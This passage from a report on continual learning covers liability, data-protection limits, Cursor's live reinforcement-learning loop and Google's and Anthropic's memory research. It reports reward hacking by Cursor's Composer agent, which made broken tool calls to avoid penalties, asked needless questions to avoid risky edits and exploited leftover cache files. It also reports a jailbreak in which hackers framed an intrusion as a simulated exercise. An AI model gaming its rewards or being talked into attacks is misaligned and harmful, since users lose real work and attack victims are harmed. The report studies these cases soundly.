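These cases concern what a company released or put on its website. None was decided on the basis of weights that had changed through use, and no court appears to have decided such a case. U.S. courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as a product, a service or protected speech.

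Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. Whether it covers a model's output is another open question, and learning from users could complicate it. If users taught a model a false claim and the model repeated it, the developer might argue that the claim came from the users. The argument looks weak, since the developer chose the training data and the model composed the sentence, but the developer of a frozen model would have even less basis for it.

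### What a developer may learn from

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to train on personal data. It can ask for consent, which people can withdraw at any time. It can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who can then object. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interests to train on its users' public posts. Private conversations are more sensitive than public posts, and using details about someone's health normally requires that person's explicit consent.

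People can also ask a company to erase their data. Regulators disagree about whether this right applies to a model's weights. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that each model needs its own assessment, and that a regulator could order a company to delete a model trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission had already imposed a similar remedy in 2021, when it required the photo app Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed from users' pictures without proper permission.

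An order to delete models trained on unlawful data would be especially damaging to a developer that updates one set of weights for all customers, because it could cover every checkpoint made since the data was first used. If each customer had a separate adapter, the developer could delete only the affected one.

Contracts restrict training further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to train their general models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. In 2025, OpenAI offered some API customers free tokens for sharing their data. Consumers have weaker protection. OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked users of its consumer plans whether it may train on their conversations, and it keeps the conversations of those who agree for up to five years.

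These promises would still leave the developer plenty of text. Suppose a service handles 10 trillion tokens a day, 70% of them from businesses, and half the consumer traffic comes from people who refuse to let their text be used. After excluding both groups, the developer could use 1.5 trillion tokens a day, 15 times as many as a 1% sample of all traffic would contain.

The missing data would be the most useful for learning a job. If the programmer who corrected her assistant about pnpm works through a company account, her correction can't be used in a shared update, and neither can most of the code reviews and customer-service cases where an assistant could learn how people work. Per-customer weights avoid this problem because the customer asks for the training and keeps the result. Personal data in the examples still needs a legal basis, and an employee may object to her employer's choice.

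### One injury under three designs

Suppose a company runs a bodybuilding app on a frontier developer's model and has agreed to share its data with the developer. The app's users want to train through injuries, and they reward answers that recommend high doses of a common painkiller. The model learns to recommend them. Beth, who lives in Germany and has never used the app, asks a chatbot built on the same model how much she can take for a bad back. She follows its answer and damages her liver. The chatbot came on the market after 8 December 2026, and a court accepts that its advice can make it a defective product.

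| Design | Could the habit reach Beth? | Whom she could claim against |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Only if the developer trains a later release on the app's data | The developer, if the released model was already defective |
| Shared update | Yes, through the new checkpoint | The developer, and any other company that sold the chatbot under its own name |
| Per-customer weights | Only if she uses the bodybuilding app | The app company, and probably the developer |

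Beth has to prove that the chatbot was unsafe and that it caused her injury, but she does not have to show where the habit came from. A court can ease her burden of proof if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can't reduce her compensation by blaming the app's users, because under the directive a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The developer can't exclude that liability in its terms of use either.

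If a health company had built the chatbot on the developer's model, each company could be liable for the whole loss. If Beth had lost €40,000, for example, she could collect all of it from either one, and the two companies would then settle the shares between them. The bodybuilding company would probably owe her nothing under the directive, because it didn't make the chatbot she used. She might have a claim against it under national law if it had knowingly encouraged the dangerous ratings.

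If the company had never agreed to share its data, the developer would also have broken its contract. That would not change Beth's claim, but it would make it harder for the developer to recover money from the company.

With per-customer weights, the habit stays in the bodybuilding app's adapter, so suppose instead that Beth uses the app. The app company counts as a manufacturer because it sells the product under its own name. The developer is probably liable too if it hosts the adapter and sells the tuning service, because it has agreed to the modification. If the app company had downloaded an open-weight model and tuned it on its own machines, the developer could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. A company that substantially modifies a product in this way becomes its manufacturer.

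Wilf-Townsend describes a harder case. A developer trains its model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change unintentionally and is the least able of the three to detect it. The directive wouldn't help the clients, because discrimination is not among the types of damage it covers. They would need to rely on anti-discrimination law, under which a claim will often reach the insurer or its agent before the developer. Wilf-Townsend thinks this separation of expertise from control may push regulators to monitor individual copies of a model, which would create privacy problems.

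### Liability for leaving a fault in place

A developer can also be liable for failing to change a model. Under the directive, a manufacturer that could have supplied an update necessary for safety can't escape liability by arguing that the danger emerged after release. If researchers published a simple way to make a medical assistant recommend lethal doses, the developer's legal position would get worse with each month it left the assistant unprotected. In the United States, a company that ignored such reports might also face claims for negligence or for failing to warn its customers.

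However, a recital makes clear that the directive does not by itself oblige anyone to supply updates, and a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. A developer can also deal with a fault without training on live use, by changing the filters or the system prompt or by withdrawing the model. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep the ability to correct a model quickly, but they can already do this with a frozen model by adjusting the software around it.

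Snapshots complicate legal responsibility because developers promise not to change them. Suppose a health company keeps its chatbot on an old snapshot with a known fault, although the developer has offered a corrected version. An injured patient could claim against the health company, and perhaps against the developer for still serving the old snapshot. The developer's promise to the health company not to change the snapshot would be no defence against the patient's claim. The developer could add a safety exception to that promise, as OpenAI does in its retirement policy, and withdraw the snapshot early.

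## Models that are already updated from live use

The code-editor company Cursor already trains models on its users' reactions and deploys the updated models to all of them, sometimes several times a day. Its engineers have described the method in some detail, and most of the reported results come only from them.

### Training a model to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab may show a suggestion whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a large record of what people accepted and rejected.

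Wrong suggestions distract programmers. In 2022, a programmer who examined GitHub's assistant Copilot found that it used a separate small model to score each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to hold back. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

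0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when users would accept it more than 25% of the time. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training method, called policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

average of *R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the model's action, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave that action, *R* is the reward, and ∇ denotes the slopes with respect to the weights. Each step makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

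The formula is correct only if the average is taken over the current model's outputs. Suppose the previous version made a certain suggestion 50% of the time and the new one makes it 5% of the time. The old records contain the suggestion ten times too often, so training on them would mostly correct something the model now rarely does. Engineers can weight each record by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but a suggestion that has gone from 1% to 50% then gets a weight of 50, and a few unusual reactions to it can dominate the update.

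Cursor avoided the problem by collecting fresh data, which meant getting each new version to users quickly. In September 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, people therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones. Tab had mostly improved at recognising when to show nothing, which is useful but a much smaller change than learning to write better code.

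### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits a whole project. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they extended the Tab method to it. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. A simulation can copy the programmer's computer closely, but it is much harder to imitate the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes her mind and rejects work. Training on real sessions removes the need to imitate her.

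Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, and its software records how users respond.
2. The company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint to users.

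The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model that Cursor is adjusting. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Fresh data is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Users' reactions are only a rough guide to quality, and a Hacker News commenter suggested that people accept some edits only because changing them would be more work. If users keep half of all edits, the measured rate will typically be off by about five percentage points by chance in a sample of 100 edits, and by 0.05 points in a sample of a million. Larger batches reduce this random error but don't correct a bias that all users share, such as a tendency to keep code that looks tidy.

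The main test suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and has a shorter description. Cursor also has smaller tests of whether a model follows instructions, handles interruptions and leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question.

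In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, run behind Cursor's Auto setting, which chooses the model for the user, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waited 10.3% less for responses. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of the first two gains is due to chance. Given Cursor's traffic, the sample may have been very large.

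The gains come from changes between checkpoints. Once Cursor has deployed a checkpoint, its weights stay fixed until the next one replaces it, and they are the same for every user. If the programmer who prefers pnpm used Composer, her correction would probably count as a dissatisfied follow-up, but reactions from teams that use npm would train the model in the opposite direction. At most, a shared model could learn a general habit from her, such as checking which package manager a project uses before installing anything.

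### When avoiding a task pays

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved the tools Composer calls to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

The arithmetic is the same as in Tab's reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the zero earned by a broken call. Cursor chose the zero reward for Tab on purpose, so that the model could show nothing when it was unsure, but in Composer's training the zero was an accident of data cleaning. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

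The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward encouraged it to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor's engineers noticed the change while monitoring the system and adjusted the reward.

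This habit could also have improved one of the published measures, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose there are 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky. Users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, so 86 edits survive. If the model asks a question instead of making ten of the risky edits, 81 of the remaining 90 survive, or 90%. The rate has risen, although users have got less done. There is no sign that Composer 1.5's 2.28% gain came about this way, but a company that judged its updates by this measure alone could mistake such a change for an improvement.

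Cursor's engineers argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with, because real users complain when it fails to do its job, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and on users noticing what they have lost. Programmers will notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but the users who voted for GPT-4o's flattering responses in 2025 rewarded the flaw.

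### Composer 2 and its successors

Cursor released Composer 2 in the same month that it published its account of live training. Cursor started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on a large amount of code, and then applied reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that resembled real sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for the unmodified Kimi. The technical report attributes the gain over Kimi to these two training steps.

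The 17-point gain over Composer 1.5 came with a new model and a large training run, while the live loop had changed user behaviour by 2% or 3%. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that live use has so far refined Cursor's models more than it has taught them new abilities.

Cursor did not at first disclose that it had built on Moonshot's Kimi model. A comment on Hacker News quotes a statement that leaving the Kimi base out of the company's blog posts "was a miss". A commenter in the same discussion doubted that anyone could run such a loop without very expensive regression tests and a serious risk of forgetting, and recommended waiting for three to six months of proven use. Cursor has not published a long-run comparison that would settle the question.

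Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint for the next version, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. It did not say whether the new model kept anything that Composer had learned from live users. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it. Reward hacking happened in this simulated training too, where no users were present to object. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the outline of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface.

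Composer 2.5 also introduced a more precise kind of feedback. A session may include hundreds of tool calls, so a single reward at the end gives little information about which one was wrong. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the tools that exist, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give those improved probabilities without the hint. In principle, a live loop could use a user's correction as the hint, though Cursor describes hints that it wrote itself.

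### What xAI claimed for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has made the boldest claim that a general chatbot learns from its users. On 7 December 2025, Musk promised Grok 4.20 in three or four weeks (Dataconomy, 2025), but the public beta arrived on 17 February 2026, and a second beta followed on 3 March. According to *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, the model had a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updated its abilities every week based on real-world use. On 28 March, Musk posted that Grok was getting faster and smarter every week.

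Musk's promise of weekly improvement comes from the developer, but how the improvement works is much less certain. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* infers some form of continuous training from the promise itself. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, collects data and learns from it, and mentions weekly notes on new capabilities. Neither source gives measurements like Cursor's or evidence that users' conversations changed the weights. A developer can also improve a chatbot every week by changing only the software around its weights, and users would find it hard to tell the difference.

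The evidence is firmer for a slower route, in which data from live use goes into an ordinary training run. In May 2026, Musk said xAI had used extensive data from Cursor to train a model with 1.5 trillion weights, according to AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026). People's work in one product could thus shape a general model months after they did it.

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and xAI became SpaceXAI. xAI and Cursor had released Grok 4.5 in July. Cursor described Grok 4.5 as the first model it had built for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer run of supplementary training, example answers that Grok 4.5 had regenerated, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, but does not mention live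 reactions. According to Cursor, Grok 4.7 had a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Cursor may still use its loop on these models without saying so, but it has published no evidence that the loop works on a general model.

### Are the large laboratories shipping checkpoints faster?

A common theory is that OpenAI and Anthropic now train one model continuously and periodically release a checkpoint under a new version number. OpenAI does say that it regularly updates the model behind its chat-latest alias, and it updated GPT-4o several times under one name. OpenAI's statements describe replacing checkpoints and do not establish that live use supplied the training data.

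The claim about numbered versions is mostly inference. Matching token counts suggest that several GPT models share a base, and that several Claude models do too. But a company can return to one base and repeat the later stages of training with better tasks, as Cursor appears to have done for Composer 2.5. So two releases may share a base even if the second didn't continue from the first.

Release dates show how often the companies replace their best models. The table tracks the strongest general model each company sold to the public, leaving out coding-only versions such as GPT-5.3-Codex. For Anthropic, that is the Opus line until June 2026 and Fable after that. Gaps are in calendar months because some models reached selected customers first.

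| OpenAI | Released | Gap in months | Anthropic | Released | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1 |
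| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 2 |

The most recent releases were GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic. Each company replaced its model seven times in 15 months, or about once every two months. At its fastest pace, Cursor would produce about 300 checkpoints in two months.

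The gaps between flagship releases are not clearly shrinking. OpenAI's first three and last three gaps both average 2.3 months. Anthropic's average fell from 2.7 to 2.0 months, but its shortest gaps were in May and June, and they have lengthened since. The result also depends on which models count as flagships. Including Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July, and Opus 5.5, released in September, would shorten its average gap to 1.7 months. OpenAI's last gap would have been shorter if the company had not held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The record so far doesn't support the forecast of weekly or daily flagship releases, though 15 months is a short time to judge by.

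### What would not carry over to a general model

Cursor's loop depends on several advantages that a developer of general models lacks. The most obvious is that Composer is built only for software engineering. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Cursor and Fireworks argue that a model's weights have finite capacity, and that using all of it for one task makes the model better at that task and cheaper to run. Outside tests give this some support. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in The Batch newsletter, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 at high reasoning settings. In its fast mode, Composer cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

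Specialisation also makes forgetting less of a problem. If many small updates gradually made Composer worse at poetry or medical questions, few of its users would care, and Cursor would have little reason to test for it. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to check every subject its customers use it for, because an update that improved coding could cause an unnoticed loss in French or tax law.

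Cursor also gets unusually quick and concrete feedback. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and the company can see in its own editor whether the code is still there later. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and the chatbot's developer sees only the conversation and perhaps a rating.

Even in coding this advantage may shrink. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a person looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. If a task takes eight hours and a new checkpoint ships every five, the feedback will be about a model that Cursor has already replaced. The company would have to update the model less often or train on older data. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring back the serving costs of private weights.

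The third difference is how much harm a bad update could do. Cursor decides whether to ship a checkpoint by testing its coding ability and behaviour, which fits into a five-hour cycle. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. An update to such a model could strengthen a dangerous skill or weaken the training that restrains it, so OpenAI could not rely on a coding benchmark to approve the update.

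In August 2026, hackers persuaded Cursor's agent that an intrusion was a simulated exercise, and it helped them attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Cursor's editor also runs other companies' models, so the attack may not have involved Composer. But a loop that rewards an agent for completing whatever its user asks could make this kind of deception easier, unless tests before each release check for it.

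A developer of general-purpose models could copy Cursor's loop in a single product. For example, OpenAI could train a separate variant of Astra for Codex, its coding tool, on the edits that programmers keep, and leave the main model unchanged. This would provide quick feedback and limit the damage from forgetting. The variant would still inherit Astra's knowledge of hacking and biology, so each update would need at least some of the dangerous-capability tests that Cursor's published cycle does not include.

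## What developers have said and shown about continual learning

Cursor already trains a coding model on data from live use. So far, the companies that build the leading general models have mostly produced forecasts, research papers, and better ways for a frozen model to keep notes.

### Who said what

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said the industry would not solve it within a few years. Transformer gathered several responses in January 2026. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported related statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

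| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2025 | Some evidence suggests that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" | Opinion, with no deadline |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Agreed with Patel that its absence is a major bottleneck | Opinion |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Forecast |
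| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Google is exploring whether models can keep learning after training | Research interest |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | OpenAI is building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Target for a different technology |

Only Douglas gave a date for continual learning itself. Amodei set no deadline, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute his remark, and the quoted words do not describe his evidence. Hassabis presented continual learning as an open question. He contrasted it with games such as chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. A program can easily check whether a chess move is legal, but he said the real world is "way messier".

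Altman's target and Hassabis's research could each succeed without the other, although Axios treats them as one subject, which it calls recursive self-improvement. OpenAI could have an automated researcher that designs a better model every month and still freeze each model on release. Composer learns from its users every few hours but does not design models.

None of these statements promises customers a product. Elon Musk's unverified claim of weekly gains for Grok comes closest.

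### Titans, Nested Learning and Hope

Google has published the most connected line of research on continual learning. It began in December 2024 with Titans, which has a trainable memory module, and the same group followed with Nested Learning in November 2025.

The group's starting point is that a standard language model has memory at two extremes, a context that changes with every token and weights that never change after training. Nested Learning fills the gap with a chain of blocks, each of which updates its weights at its own rate. A block with an interval of *C* steps stays fixed until the interval ends, then changes once:

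new weights = old weights − sum over the last *C* steps of (learning rate × slope)

If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the first changes ten times as often. It learns recent material quickly but also loses it quickly, while the slower block keeps what it has learned for longer.

The group built a prototype called Hope. According to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, a version with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, narrowly beat several rival designs on language and reasoning tests. The roboticist Chris Paxton wrote that a model of that size still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, how close the work came to continual learning, he said it might be enough, but he doubted it.

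Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more critical. He told Transformer that the idea was already around and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to give the model packaged data, he said, and engineers still have to specify which parts should change and when. Running several learning systems side by side also makes it hard to find which one caused a problem. In Liu's view, a system would learn as people do only if it collected its own examples from new experiences, worked out what problem it faced, and added the lesson without losing old ones. Google's tests measured only the last of these abilities.

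Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, also thought that forgetting remained unsolved, but he credited the design with reducing interference between old and new learning in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

### How the sleep method works

On 27 October 2026, Google Research publicised the next step in a blog post by Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni. According to Search Engine Journal, people shared the work online as a model that makes itself smarter. The researchers had already released a first version in September 2025.

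Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose that a model alternate between two phases. While awake it takes in new material, which its fast blocks hold. While asleep it receives no new material, and software moves the contents of the fast blocks into slower ones. This first stage of sleep, consolidation, has four steps:

1. The software calculates the next update to a fast block but does not apply it yet.
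2. It switches on a small new set of weights, much like a LoRA adapter, in the next slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, until the model with the update answers as the model did without it.
4. It applies the update and clears any temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

The new weights in the slower block preserve what the update would otherwise erase from the fast block. All other weights stay frozen during step 3, which protects older knowledge from the new training.

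The training in step 3 uses the model's earlier state as a teacher. Part of the training signal compares the two versions' token probabilities. The researchers found that this alone left the updated model holding the knowledge without using it well, so they added a reward for finishing the teacher's texts as the teacher had:

reward = *γ* × same meaning + (1 − *γ*) × (1 − edits ÷ length)

A separate judging model scores "same meaning" as 1 or 0. "Edits" is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and "length" is the length of the longer text. If a continuation of 100 tokens has the right meaning but needs 20 edits, and *γ* is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The second term is zero for texts that differ too much.

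To supply the new weights, the researchers build a reserve into the model and switch it on gradually. The slowest block can't pass its additions to a slower one, so its share of the reserve would presumably fill up if the model ran for years.

The second stage of sleep is rehearsal, which the researchers call dreaming. The model writes practice texts about recent material. At each layer that contains experts, the software adds a randomly chosen one to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would affect the weights most, plus a few random ones. For each text, it fine-tunes a separate copy of the model and checks whether the copy does better on a task. Helpful texts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write more of the helpful kind.

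This stage extends SEAL, the MIT system that trains a model on statements the model wrote. People still choose the tasks and the measure of success. Search Engine Journal objects to the viral description because the method's architecture is fixed and people set its training rules.

### What the sleep tests measured

Behrouz and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives. The table gives the best score among the competing methods in each test.

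| Test | Best competitor | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one newly learned passage | 46.7% (SEAL) | 48.9% |
| Questions about 200 newly learned passages | 43.2% (SEAL) | 46.2% |
| Abstract puzzles learned from a few examples | 72.5% (SEAL) | 80% |
| 2024 AIME maths contest, 8 billion weights | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| 2025 AIME maths contest, same model | 68.1% | 69.0% |

The gains over the best competitor are small, and some may be due to chance. The 200-passage test had 974 questions. If the methods' errors were independent, two equally good methods would differ by three points or more in nearly one such test in five, though chance plays a smaller role here because the methods answered the same questions. The puzzle test had only eight tasks, so a lead of 7.5 points is about half of one puzzle. The researchers had also removed puzzles that standard methods could not solve before running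 that test.

Most of the gain in learning new facts came from rehearsal. Without it, the score on the single-passage test fell from 48.9% to 35.7%, not far above the 33.4% from ordinary fine-tuning.

Consolidation mattered more in the experiment closest to continual learning. Models had to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, neither of which was in their pretraining data. A model that learned both languages only from its context did much worse than when it learned one alone. Hope with three consolidation stages nearly matched its single-language results. Fine-tuning caused so much forgetting that, on at least one language, it did worse than learning from context. The experiment tested only two languages in a row, far fewer tasks than an assistant would encounter in a week of work.

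The models were also small. The maths tests used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and several other tests used Llama models of no more than 8 billion. Search Engine Journal adds that Google's post does not include how much compute a sleep cycle needs or a plan to use the method in a product, and that no outside team has replicated the results. The new facts came from documents, so the results do not show that a model can learn from its users' chats.

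A service with millions of users would also face a choice that did not arise in these experiments, because each user's copy of the fast blocks would hold different material while awake. Google could consolidate all of it into one model, but this shared update would carry the risks of poisoning and leaked secrets. Or it could let each copy sleep separately and pay to store and serve weights for each customer. Either way, the developer would do best to check the material before each sleep. Search Engine Journal's columnist calls this interval the consolidation window, because a false fact is easy to correct until the software writes it into the slow weights.

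### The case for leaving the weights alone

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and works at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find too interesting to leave alone. He expects continued scaling, without a special method, to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz argues for the weaker claim that language models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

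Patel, who disagrees with Lambert, has set out the argument for long contexts in more detail in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast. He notes that models need vastly more examples than people do during training, but the developer pays for that once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have been getting better at this. New employees often need six months before they are worth their salary. On this argument, if a context window could hold six months of work, a company might never need to change the weights.

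An employee who reads, hears and writes 200 tokens a minute, eight hours a day, would go through roughly 12 million tokens in 125 working days, several times what the largest context windows in common use can hold. At 100 kilobytes per token, the KV cache would take up 1.2 TB, more than the weights of a trillion-weight model at one byte each, and every employee would need a separate one. Long contexts can therefore replace learning on the job only if developers find a much more compact way to store them, or if the model keeps a short record of what matters.

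In research Anthropic published on 6 November 2026, Claude reviews and reorganises its own notes while idle between sessions, correcting mistakes as it goes. Like Google, Anthropic calls this dreaming, but its method changes only text files, whereas Google's changes the model's weights.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the tests, which used the video game *Pokémon Red*. Each model received a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from 2025, had filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one of the badges that mark progress. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It recorded only what the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had tried. Fable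 5 is a stronger model in most respects, so its better notes can't be the only reason it won more badges.

A second test isolated the effect of the notes. Claude had to cross a cave system, but had wrongly noted that a building at the entrance was on the far side. Each time it left the building, it assumed that it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. Claude compared its notes with the exact log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, it reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single episode, and dreaming would probably not correct a wrong belief that nothing in the log contradicts.

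Each generation of models also takes better notes than the last, which supports Lambert. According to A1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”*, Anthropic ran a test called Continual Learning Bench on several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 only proposed hypotheses, Opus 4.7 began to compile what it had learned into reference documents, and Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process. When the researchers told the models to record only failures, the two Opus models lost much of the benefit of having a memory, because they had chosen better on their own what to write down. Sonnet 4.6 lost less under the same rule.

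This kind of memory is already available commercially. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs*, a post on the PaperAgent blog, reports that Anthropic launched it as "dreaming" for agents it hosts for businesses, and that OpenAI has introduced a feature with the same name. The blog is a weak source for the claim about OpenAI.

### Learning from feedback with frozen weights

Tablan and colleagues also used the bank experiment to test how much the kind of feedback matters. Besides the agent without notes and the one that received the correct actions after a failure, they ran a third version, on Mistral Large only, that was told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

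Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% when it was told only the result, and 17.0% with corrections. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes, compared with five when it was told only the result. But the lessons it worked out for itself lasted better. After passing a task, it passed again on the next attempt 88% of the time when it was told only the result, compared with 65% with corrections.

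Another model's notes could help even more. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Claude Sonnet 5's notes, much more often than when it read its own.

The researchers argue that the agent was not just looking up stored answers, because each note was a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and a different model could use the rules. They acknowledge that they did not test new kinds of task.

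One of their own results shows why that matters. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round it had notes from nearly all of them. Yet in that round it did about as well as the agent without notes. The notes helped when the same situation came up again, but hardly at all with new problems. The researchers suggest this is because the tasks had little in common. A real bank's cases may overlap more. But an employee with a month's experience usually handles unfamiliar cases better too, and the agent showed no sign of that. The feedback it received was also always correct, unlike feedback from real customers.

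### Why Patel wants the weights to change

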